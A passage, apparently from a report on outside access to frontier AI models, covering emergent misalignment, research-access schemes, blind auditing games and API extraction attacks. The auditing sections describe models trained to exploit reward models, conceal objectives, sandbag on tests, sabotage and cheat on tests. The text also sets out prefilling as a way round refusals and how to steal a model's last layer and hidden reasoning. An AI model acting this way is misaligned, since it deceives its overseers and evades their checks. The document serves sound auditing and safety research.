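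OpenAI's researchers could also use models that the company doesn't sell. They repeated the fine-tuning on a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training neither caused the effect nor protected against it in this experiment. Even before the fine-tuning, the helpful-only version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, which outsiders could not have discovered without access to it. About half of those answers recommended suicide to people who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives.

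Outsiders' work prompted this study, but it was not independent scrutiny because the company was examining its own product. Outsiders can't repeat the central experiment because they don't have GPT-4o's activations or the text used to train the autoencoder. The best independent support comes from Soligo and colleagues, who found a similar direction in an open model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case for an audit, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could produce it at will.

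OpenAI could have shared some of the benefit of internal access, without giving outsiders that access, by measuring the toxic persona latent in every model that a customer fine-tuned and reporting the result. A single number for each model would have revealed very little about GPT-4o, and would have given customers like Betley and colleagues information they could not get by questioning the model.

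### What researchers say they need

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) provides the best evidence on which kinds of access matter to researchers. It classifies 66 papers on AI safety by the access each one used, and draws on interviews with 12 researchers. The table gives the number of papers by where their researchers worked.

| Researchers | Their own organisation's models | API | Open-weight models | A mixture |
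|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Both together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 19 papers on alignment (how to make models behave as people want) relied on an API alone, and almost three quarters involved fine-tuning. The sample leans towards company research because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five companies and added papers that cited those. It also dates from April 2023, before Betley and colleagues showed how much a fine-tuning API could reveal.

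Seven of the 12 interviewees said that access largely determined which projects they took on. One said that without a practical way to fine-tune a model, "I basically won't be able to do the project". Eight complained that companies said too little about the models on their APIs. The paper describes a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to the human feedback in its training, and learned after publishing that the model had not been trained that way.

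Interviewees who tested models only by questioning them were more content, although a doctoral student said that running enough queries for a statistically sound result could get expensive. Researchers who study models' insides wanted nearly full access. They disagreed about whether a company could offer that through an API without revealing its designs.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a special API for research with five main features:

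1. information about each model, such as its size, training data and fine-tuning;
2. output scores and control over how the software picks words from them;
3. continued access to old versions;
4. fine-tuning, with details of the method;
5. families of related models that differ in size or training.

One proposal was to give the more sensitive kinds of access only to researchers the company trusted, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. An independent board would decide who qualified.

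### What the companies offer in late 2026

The main research schemes offer much less than this. They mostly give researchers money to spend on services that are already on sale.

| Scheme | Who qualifies | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | People at universities and other research organisations, and non-profits doing research | Up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for 12 months | Non-public models, exemption from usage rules |
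| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | People working on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | $1,000 of API credits, occasionally more | Non-public models, fine-tuning, exemption from usage rules |
| Gemini Academic Program (Google) | People at academic institutions and academic research organisations | Credits for the API of Gemini, Google's family of models | Applicants without an academic affiliation |
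| Google Cloud research credits | Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students at academic or non-profit research institutions in listed countries | Credits for Google's cloud services, up to $1,000 for doctoral students | For-profit institutions |

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that the company reviews applications four times a year, checks whether each one fits its research priorities, and does not extend credits past their expiration date. OpenAI invites research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and suggests asking whether researchers can identify the concepts a model is using. Wang and colleagues answered a similar question using GPT-4o's activations, but the program's credits pay only for OpenAI's public models, through an API that doesn't provide activations.

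Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month for researcher access. According to its page *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company may reject any application without giving a reason, and applicants who hear nothing after the monthly review can assume they were rejected. Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API. The page mentions only a preview of fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, through Amazon's cloud service.

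Google's terms leave even more to the company. *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* states that Google grants and removes access and credits at its own discretion. The offer was still open in June 2026, according to a copy of Google's page on Tech Dev Notes (2026). The cloud credits are closer to raw compute, since a researcher can use them to rent processors and run an open-weight model. Applicants submit a proposal and a cost estimate, and Google promises a decision within six to eight weeks in its *Application guidelines*. Google limits this scheme to people whose institutions exist for the public benefit, so a researcher without an institution doesn't qualify.

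A thousand dollars is enough for a modest study of a model's answers, but it would cover little of a study like Schreiber and Goldstein's, which evaluated more than a million responses. The budget would allow less than a tenth of a cent to generate each response and have a model grade it.

OpenAI has also begun to withdraw its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, the same month Schreiber and Goldstein published their replication, it told developers that organisations that had not used its self-serve fine-tuning could no longer start training jobs. Active customers can continue until 6 January 2027, according to an email that a customer posted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat Betley and colleagues' experiment on one of its models unless the company makes an exception.

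Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a fine-tuning service to make a model misaligned, with training data that looks innocuous enough to get past filters for harmful examples. A company worried about this could restrict the service to researchers it had vetted, as Bucknall and Trager suggested. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes fine-tuning in the terms of its research scheme.

### Bans for testing in good faith

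To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it for that help. This usually breaks the company's terms of use, and the company may close her account. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers, among them Percy Liang of Stanford University and the journalist Julia Angwin, signed an open letter about the problem. ReadWrite, a technology news site, reported that they complained of broad rules against misuse having a "chilling effect" on people who tested models without approval. The signatories feared legal action as well as bans. OpenAI had recently described attempts by *The New York Times* to probe ChatGPT for copyright violations as hacking.

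The letter asked for a "safe harbor", a commitment not to act against responsible testers. It also asked for direct channels for reporting faults, so that researchers could get a response without embarrassing companies on social media.

The companies have since made some exceptions, but they have not made a general promise in their research schemes. OpenAI tells researchers that it supports responsible safety work but that its usage policies still apply to them. Anyone who thinks OpenAI suspended their account by mistake can appeal, but a cautious researcher or a university lawyer would want assurance before the work begins.

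Anthropic says its research scheme does not exempt participants from its rules, and that it acts when an organisation's prompts break them too often. It offers two other routes. People who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them, but this is of little use to critics without such a contact. People who try to get round the model's refusals can apply to a paid bug bounty programme, which meets part of the letter's request for reporting channels.

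A company can have trouble telling researchers from criminals, because both may send the same prompt. Knowing who is asking would mostly solve this. A researcher could register her name, institution and general subject in advance, and the company could promise not to ban her for tests within that subject. She would lose some secrecy, so it would be better for an outside body to keep the register, as with the logs of a hosted service.

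Newer models have added another obstacle: they often refuse requests or block them with a filter, so a test can fail without anybody closing an account. *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay, was written in late June 2026, before its author had heard safety researchers complain about refusals. Several then did so in the comments. One said that safeguards against cyberattacks had been a "huge issue" for their work on controlling AI systems that might not be trustworthy, even with Claude Opus 4.8. Another, who works on long-term strategy, had used Anthropic's newer model Fable for about five days and said it had blocked the work reasonably often. These few reports are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give approved organisations more freedom in computer security research, but knew of none for research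 on AI development itself.

### Models that change or disappear

The other long-standing complaint is that researchers can't repeat experiments on a model the company has replaced. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted old models to stay available after new ones came out, to check earlier results and make fair comparisons.

The emergent misalignment experiments illustrate the risk that a company will retire a model outsiders are studying. OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but said that nothing was changing in the API for the time being, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026). *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's forum, later gave 23 July 2026 as the API shutdown date for several audio and search versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's stated reasons were reliability and a simpler choice of models. OpenAI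 will also switch off customers' fine-tuned models when it retires the models they came from, so outsiders will lose every insecure-code version they made from GPT-4o once GPT-4o itself leaves the API.

Anthropic has done more to address this complaint. In special cases, it gives researchers API access to models it no longer sells generally. Researchers apply separately and pay the standard price. This covers some of what Bucknall and Trager asked for, although Anthropic still decides which cases are special. The commitment would be firmer if Anthropic named the models and said how long each would stay available.

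Keeping an old model running takes up processors and staff time, and probably few people would use it. A company could use less of both by running the model only for a few weeks a year, when researchers have booked time. Researchers can repeat the open-weight half of the emergent misalignment experiments without this arrangement.

### Should outsiders have the same models as staff?

Some people in AI safety now also want access so that AI can do some of their research. *Model access for third-parties* argues, mainly for this reason, that safety researchers, auditors and others outside the companies should be able to use the same models as the companies' own employees. It predicts that the public will get models three to six months after company staff, and suggests that closing this gap could be worth more than making the outside organisations ten times larger.

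The essay lists five causes of the gap, from most to least worrying: companies never release the model, they release it late, they add safeguards that don't bind their own staff, they charge too much or limit use, or they don't let outsiders fine-tune it. When the essay appeared, the companies were not selling access to their most powerful models. Newer models have since gone on sale, and OpenAI's developer pages now include a guide to moving to GPT-6, so for now late release may matter more than refusal to release.

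The argument depends on progress speeding up. Suppose that *U*(*T*) is how many times faster research goes with the best internal model at time *T*, and that outsiders' models are δ months behind. Staff then have an advantage of

*U*(*T*) / *U*(*T* − δ)

For a given δ, this ratio stays the same if progress is exponential and grows if progress is faster than that. With figures the essay takes from a forecasting model for software research, a three-month lag gives an advantage of about 1.4 in June 2028 (2.8 against 2) and about 9 in February 2029 (84 against 9). These forecasts have very little evidence behind them so far. The author admits that they probably overstate the gap, because outsiders do other kinds of work in which AI will help less. The general point still holds for any acceleration, and even a constant advantage would matter to an auditor checking work that a company's staff had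 done with better tools.

One commenter distinguished between using a model to get work done and studying the model itself, which depends more on fine-tuning and access to the model's internals. The essay ranks fine-tuning last among the causes of the gap, which is reasonable for people who use models but wrong for those who study them. Anyone could buy access to GPT-4o when Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment. Getting the newest model a few months sooner would not have shown them why their fine-tuned model had turned malicious.

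OpenAI's largest offer to academics is for using its models rather than examining them. In July 2026 it announced free access to its leading models for 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). The offer runs through 2027 and includes GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and each researcher can invite four colleagues from the same institution, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). If a company can afford this for people who use its models, cost is a weak reason to give people who examine them only $1,000 each.

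For a researcher who uses a closed model as an assistant, API credits pay for both access to the model and the processors that run it. This is convenient, but if the company closes her account, she loses both, and so loses the model she was studying as well as the assistant helping her study it. Groups that receive large credits would therefore benefit from keeping some money to rent processors and run open-weight models, even when those models are weaker.

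## Blind auditing games: the same model examined with different access

The groups that studied emergent misalignment had different access, but they also worked on different models and knew what they were looking for. A fair test of how much access helps would keep the model the same, vary the access, and not tell the examiners what is wrong. Researchers approximate this with auditing games. A red team trains a model to have a hidden trait. Blue teams then examine the model without knowing how the red team trained it, and report what they think is wrong.

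Planting the trait means that somebody knows the right answer. When auditors of an ordinary model find nothing, either the model has no serious fault or they missed it, and nobody can tell which. In a game, a referee can compare the report with what the red team did. The value of a tool, or of a kind of access, is then its uplift:

uplift = success rate with it − success rate without it

### A model trained to please its grader

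In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known game, which they ran at Anthropic. Developers often train an assistant using a reward model, a second model that scores each answer in place of human judges. Reward models have quirks that an assistant can learn to exploit instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not that helped the user.

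Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the model and described how the original team had planted the objective (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

1. The red team trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, reward models like answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote, or give a country's population in brackets.
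2. The red team then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit most of these biases, but held some back. The model went on to exploit the held-back ones too, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.
3. Finally, the red team trained the model to hide all this. One of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so keeping quiet was itself a way of pleasing the grader.

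Four teams then examined the model, and three found the objective. The team that failed had only API access to the model, without its weights or training data. The successful teams' methods included interpretability, searches of the training data, and unusual ways of prompting the model.

The interpretability work used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool OpenAI later used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. Marks and colleagues had trained theirs on the model's own data, including the invented documents, which probably made the relevant features easier to find. An outside auditor would rarely have such a tool already available.

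The training data was an even more direct clue, because the invented documents describe the biases in plain language. Anyone who came across a few of them would have known most of the answer.

The unusual prompts relied on the fact that the red team had trained the model to keep its secret when speaking as an assistant. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In third-person sampling, the model continues a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. Sheshadri and colleagues give the original results as 1.2% of samples revealing something about the biases with the first method and 11.4% with the second. If each sample has a chance *p* of revealing something, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of at least one clue needs about

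*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

samples, which is 249 for the first method and 25 for the second. Either number is cheap. But the auditor also has to notice the revealing sample among the rest, and she needs control over the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, which an ordinary chat interface does not provide.

### Weights or training data?

The game is weaker evidence for white-box access than it is often taken to be. Only one team had restricted access, and it was made up of different people from the other teams. Even if access had made no difference and one team had failed for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted one.

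The result also doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference, because the team that failed had neither. The data may well have mattered more. Lamerton and Roger (2026) later found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that questioning a model never exposed its planted loyalty to a politician unless the auditors knew which politician it was, while checking the training data flagged the planted examples.

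Natural faults seldom come with documents that describe them, though. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and nothing in that code would have warned a reader that the model would start talking about killing people. Training data is most useful to an auditor when the fault resembles the data that caused it.

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a simpler training method, and their results complicate the finding about prompting. Both unusual ways of prompting exposed the objective before the final stage of training, but almost never did afterward.

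The replication used 100 samples per method. For third-person sampling, a fall from 11.4% to almost nothing can't be luck. The fall for user persona sampling could easily be luck, since a method that works 1.2% of the time finds nothing in 100 samples about 30% of the time. Still, the replication makes it plausible that the original model leaked more than it needed to, and that a red team that hid the model's objective more carefully could have defeated these prompts.

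The rebuilt model's internals did contain a clue. Sheshadri's team examined the 20 most active features in a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents, and found one that was active when the model exploited a bias. It was also active on text about chemistry and other technical subjects. The team already knew the secret when they picked out the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a blue team.

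### AuditBench: 56 models and a tireless auditor

Human teams are expensive, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers began to use AI agents as auditors. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this on a larger scale. They chose 14 traits, including flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations on AI safety. They planted each trait in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on documents that described the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method:

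14 traits × 2 ways of planting × 2 ways of hiding = 56 models

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 for each model examined.

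| What the agent had besides chat | Runs in which it found the trait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of the same three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
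| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best set-ups were all black-box. The helper model generated a wide variety of prompts, ran them all, and returned the results. This made more difference than the type of prompt. Without the helper model, the agent used the same tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

The white-box tools did better on some models than on others. Across the five of them, the average gain over plain chat depended on how the red team had trained the target:

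| How the red team planted the trait | Milder training to hide it | Stronger training to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | +0.9 points | −3.8 points |

Since the four groups are the same size, the overall gain is almost zero. Honesty steering, which adds a direction to the activations meant to make the model more truthful, lowers the overall gain. The other four tools averaged about 39%, a few points better than chat alone. On the hardest group, where the red team planted the trait through conversations and hid it with the stronger method, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

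In some cases, access to the model's internals made a large difference that the averages don't show. On one version of a model trained to be sceptical about proposed laws to regulate AI, the agent found the trait in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which had shown active features to do with government and regulation. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, it succeeded in 14. But two of the black-box tools with helpers succeeded in 15. For another trait, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, no white-box tool helped. Having the model write the user's turn worked almost every time, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

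The agent's failures also suggest that the tools are only part of the problem. Some targets cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, a good hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

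So AuditBench measures what an agent of modest ability can do with a tool, and a skilled person might do much more with the same autoencoder. Better agents may close this gap, but in late 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research, reported that activation oracles and similar tools still gave auditing agents no clear gains.

### Asking for a secret in the right way

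Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a narrower task. They trained models to use information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word. Another followed an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing it. A third answered personal questions as if it knew the user's gender. A small auditing model tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, sometimes with extra evidence from one technique.

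The best technique was prefilling, in which the auditor wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. Prefilling and a related technique, having the model write the user's turn, let the auditor succeed over 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Neither worked as well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word, but asking for it in another language helped.

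White-box tools usually improved the auditor's guesses too, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues have a convincing explanation. When someone asks directly for the secret, the model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The activations were more helpful in ordinary conversation, where the model was using the information, so the value of white-box access depends partly on which activations auditors examine.

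Cywiński's team classify prefilling as black-box because it uses only text input and output. But many companies don't let customers prefill responses, and standard API access doesn't include having a model write the user's turn. A company could offer both without revealing any of the model's internals. It would have to choose the recipients carefully, because people also use prefilling to get round refusals.

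*Pando* (2026) tested how much of the apparent benefit of white-box tools comes from getting more out of the model. It gave auditors with and without white-box access the same number of queries and the same answers, and varied whether the model explained its own behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. This is unsurprising, since a truthful model is the easy case, and auditors worry about models whose explanations of themselves are wrong.

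### Models that hide what they can do

A game at the UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of further training helping where questioning failed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) examined sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Their red team prepared five models. Two imitated a weaker model on some tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless. Two of these had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the third was a small model with extra layers that only made it look larger.

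The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts, and using probes that look for signs of deception in the activations. It classified one model out of five correctly, while a coin toss would average two and a half. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it declared fit for release was sandbagging. The probes had pointed the right way on one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

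The blue team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, including in checks after the game. The blue team used this method to identify one of them and clear one harmless model, bringing the team's score to two out of five. Time ran out before it could try the method on every model. The training also sometimes improved the harmless models, so a higher test result did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

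This helps more with finding out what a model can do than with finding out whether it was hiding that ability. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks mainly needs to know what the model can do. She could learn this through a fine-tuning service without receiving the weights, provided that the company allowed the training examples and she had at least one correct solution to each kind of task. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a planted trigger may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own.

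### Is black-box access insufficient?

These games most directly test the 2024 conclusion of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Besides the points about hidden abilities and endless possible inputs, they argue that the results depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Questioning a finished product also doesn't show whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

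They are also sceptical about asking models to explain themselves, since these explanations often don't match how a model reached its answer. An auditor with the weights can instead use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, to search automatically for inputs that make the model fail. A black-box auditor has to estimate the gradients from many queries.

People developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open-weight models, then tried them on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore get part of the benefit of white-box access to a commercial model by using a public model and some processor time.

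The games support the claim that black-box access is insufficient. Black-box methods missed the sandbagging models, and the API-only team missed the objective that Marks and colleagues planted. Even in AuditBench, where black-box tools did best, the top one failed in 42% of runs, despite ten guesses per run and a guarantee that there was something to find.

Looking inside the model may not fill the gap. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and it was at the time. AuditBench now gives some support to a narrower claim, that today's interpretability tools help an AI agent less than well-designed prompts do.

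The case for access to fine-tuning and training data is stronger, although planted traits leave unusually obvious traces in the data. The games provide little evidence about gradient-based attacks on safeguards, because none of the main ones required auditors to break a safeguard.

More access can also make an audit worse, because auditors have limited time and may spend it on a lot of ambiguous material instead of simpler work that would have succeeded. In AuditBench, agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and did worse overall. In principle, an auditor with the weights could avoid this problem by ignoring them and just asking questions.

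*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open which situations call for more than black-box access. The games suggest an order in which to ask for further access. Prefilling and plain-text continuation come first, because they helped a great deal and require little from a company. Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples comes next for anyone testing dangerous abilities, followed by the right to search the training data. Full access to internals seems most valuable to auditors who already have a specific suspicion, such as the one about political pandering in Casper and colleagues' example.

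### Planted traits and natural ones

All of this rests on planted traits, which may be easier or harder to find than the faults that arise in ordinary training.

The best evidence that they are easier comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which covers 33 test models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. The researchers ran unrelated text through each model and its version from before fine-tuning, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference revealed what the fine-tuning had been about, and an agent that could see it did much better than agents that could only ask the model questions.

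The paper concludes that such traces are artificially strong. A real assistant learns from many kinds of data at once, so the signs of any one habit would be weaker and more spread out. Cywiński's team ran into this problem in an earlier draft. They had trained two of their three kinds of model only on examples connected with the secret, and white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the model with the secret word. For the final version they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. AuditBench also mixes in some ordinary conversation, but its traits still come from narrow fine-tuning, so white-box tools may do even worse on a real assistant than they did in its tests.

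Planted traits can also be harder to find because somebody has tried to hide them, whereas a persistent user can usually notice ordinary faults such as flattery. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic with models that had learned to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. One person working with an auditing agent caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Concealment seems to account for much of the difficulty in the other games. A red team that deliberately hides a trait represents a dishonest developer, or a future system that deceives its makers, much better than it represents a careless developer.

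Most of the games also leave out a possibility that real auditors constantly face: there may be nothing to find. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted trait, so an agent isn't penalized for accusing every model of something. The UK game did include harmless models, and they hurt the blue team's results the most. A method that scores well in AuditBench could still be useless in practice if it raises an alarm about roughly half of harmless models.

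The studies also involve few people and models. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and say they can't estimate detection rates. Marks and colleagues had four teams. AuditBench has thousands of runs, but its main results come from one agent and one base model, and they differ more between its two ways of planting a trait than between many of its tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses the same type of game, acknowledges that it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Samuel Marks, who led the original game, is also an author of AuditBench, the UK study and the work on secrets, so the agreement among these four studies does not come from four separate groups.

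### Who can run a game

The original model belonged to Anthropic, so outsiders could not check the result until the replication appeared nine months later. The rebuilt model, AuditBench, the sandbagging models and the secret-keeping models are all public. Anyone with enough computing power can try a new technique on them, and no company can refuse permission or withdraw them. AuditBench includes a second set of smaller models, with 14 billion weights each, for people who can't run the 70-billion-weight models. A shared service like NDIF would suit the larger set. The traits are mild, so publishing these models adds almost nothing to what a malicious person could do with the original Llama.

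Outsiders can therefore use raw compute to find out which kinds of access to a closed model are worth having before they negotiate with a company, a use that the debate about access tends to miss. The missing experiment is a game with several teams at each level of access, in which some teams get the weights, others get only the training data, and some of the models are harmless. With models the size of AuditBench's smaller ones, a university group could afford the computing on an ordinary public grant, and the main expense would be the auditors' time.

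## What outside access can leak: model extraction, copying and evaluator security

The auditing games suggest that outsiders should ask companies for more than a chat window, but a company has to weigh each request against what the extra access could leak. When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers, but every answer reveals some information about the model. Researchers have worked out part of a commercial model from its output scores, and American companies accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models' abilities through thousands of ordinary accounts. Evaluators can also leak what a company shows them, even if they mean no harm.

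### Reading a model's width from its scores

The last step of a language model turns a short list of internal numbers, *g*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

*z* = *W* × *g*

Here *z* is the list of scores, and *W* is a fixed table of weights with one row for each token and one column for each number in *g*. The length of *g* is the model's width, which roughly indicates the model's size and which companies often keep secret. The width is far smaller than the vocabulary. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's first LLaMA models ranged from 4,096 to 8,192.

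So the scores can vary in far fewer independent ways than their number suggests. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used that fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to measure models from the outside. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Internal numbers (hidden) | Scores (visible) |
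|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| C | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

An outsider sees only the last column, where the scores for C equal the scores for A plus twice the scores for B. Any further prompt will also give a mixture of the scores for A and B, so she concludes that the width is two. In general, the number of independent score lists (the rank of the table she collects) cannot exceed the width, and it reaches the width once she has enough prompts.

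She can also put the scores for A and B side by side and use them as a substitute for *W*. The substitute can produce every score list that *W* can. But it equals *W* × *G*, where *G* is a two-by-two table of the hidden numbers for A and B. She has no way to find *G*, so she has the last layer only up to an unknown transformation.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on open models, where they could check the answer. With Pythia's 1.4-billion-weight model, each additional score list added new information until they had about 2,048 lists, which is the model's width. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of six models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

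### The cost of the attack on OpenAI's models

No commercial API that the team knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's showed the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a fixed amount, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. The team used the bias to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token *R* that they left alone. If *y* is a log-probability and *B* is the bias, then for each lifted token *i*

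*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*

so every query gives four scores relative to the reference. To find a width of 1,024, an outsider needs slightly more than 1,024 lists of slightly more than 1,024 scores each, which takes at least 1,024² ÷ 4, or about 262,000, queries. The team reported using fewer than two million on ada, one of OpenAI's older models, for about a dollar.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
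|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the tests in advance and confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures. The team chose not to extract the last layer of the three models with estimated costs and deleted the data from the attack.

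A last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 8,192, it holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run a model with only that layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing it, and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the steps further back are not simple multiplications. The result mattered because, by their account, nobody had stolen precise information about a commercial language model before, and they did it using features available to any customer.

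### What the fix took away from researchers

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The team had suggested several such defences. A company could remove the logit bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, add noise to the scores, or refuse any request that combines the bias with log-probabilities. The attack cost ten times as much without that combination.

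Each of these measures also hurts honest users. People used the bias to keep a model's answers in a fixed format and to imitate fine-tuning without changing the weights. It also helped testers who estimate rare events from probabilities. A rare word is usually not among the five most likely, but a tester could use the bias to raise the word into the top five and then calculate its original probability with the formula above. If a company forbids using the bias and probabilities together, she may have to go back to sampling thousands of answers.

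Another group found the same weakness independently. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) argues that the benefits to users outweigh the harm to companies, mainly because the scores work as a signature of the model. In the toy model, the third score is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. A reply with the scores 5, 5, 10 and 6 must have come from a different model, because the fourth score should be 5. A customer could therefore detect some kinds of unannounced change, such as the mid-test swaps that Brundage and colleagues describe, without seeing any weights.

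The companies' response was reasonable for the general public but makes less sense for approved evaluators. Learning a model's width would do a company little damage if the evaluator has signed an agreement to keep it secret, and she would again be able to measure rare events and check that she is testing the right model.

Scores can also reveal details of an input that the user's question was not about. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the 20 highest scores were enough to predict such details better than chance. This is a privacy problem for a company, but it also gives an auditor evidence of which details the model encoded. Information that a company hides can leak too. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering the hidden reasoning of several commercial models, including passages that contained users' private credentials.

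### Copying behaviour through ordinary accounts

Distillation is a much easier way for competitors to gain from a closed model than reconstructing its weights. A developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

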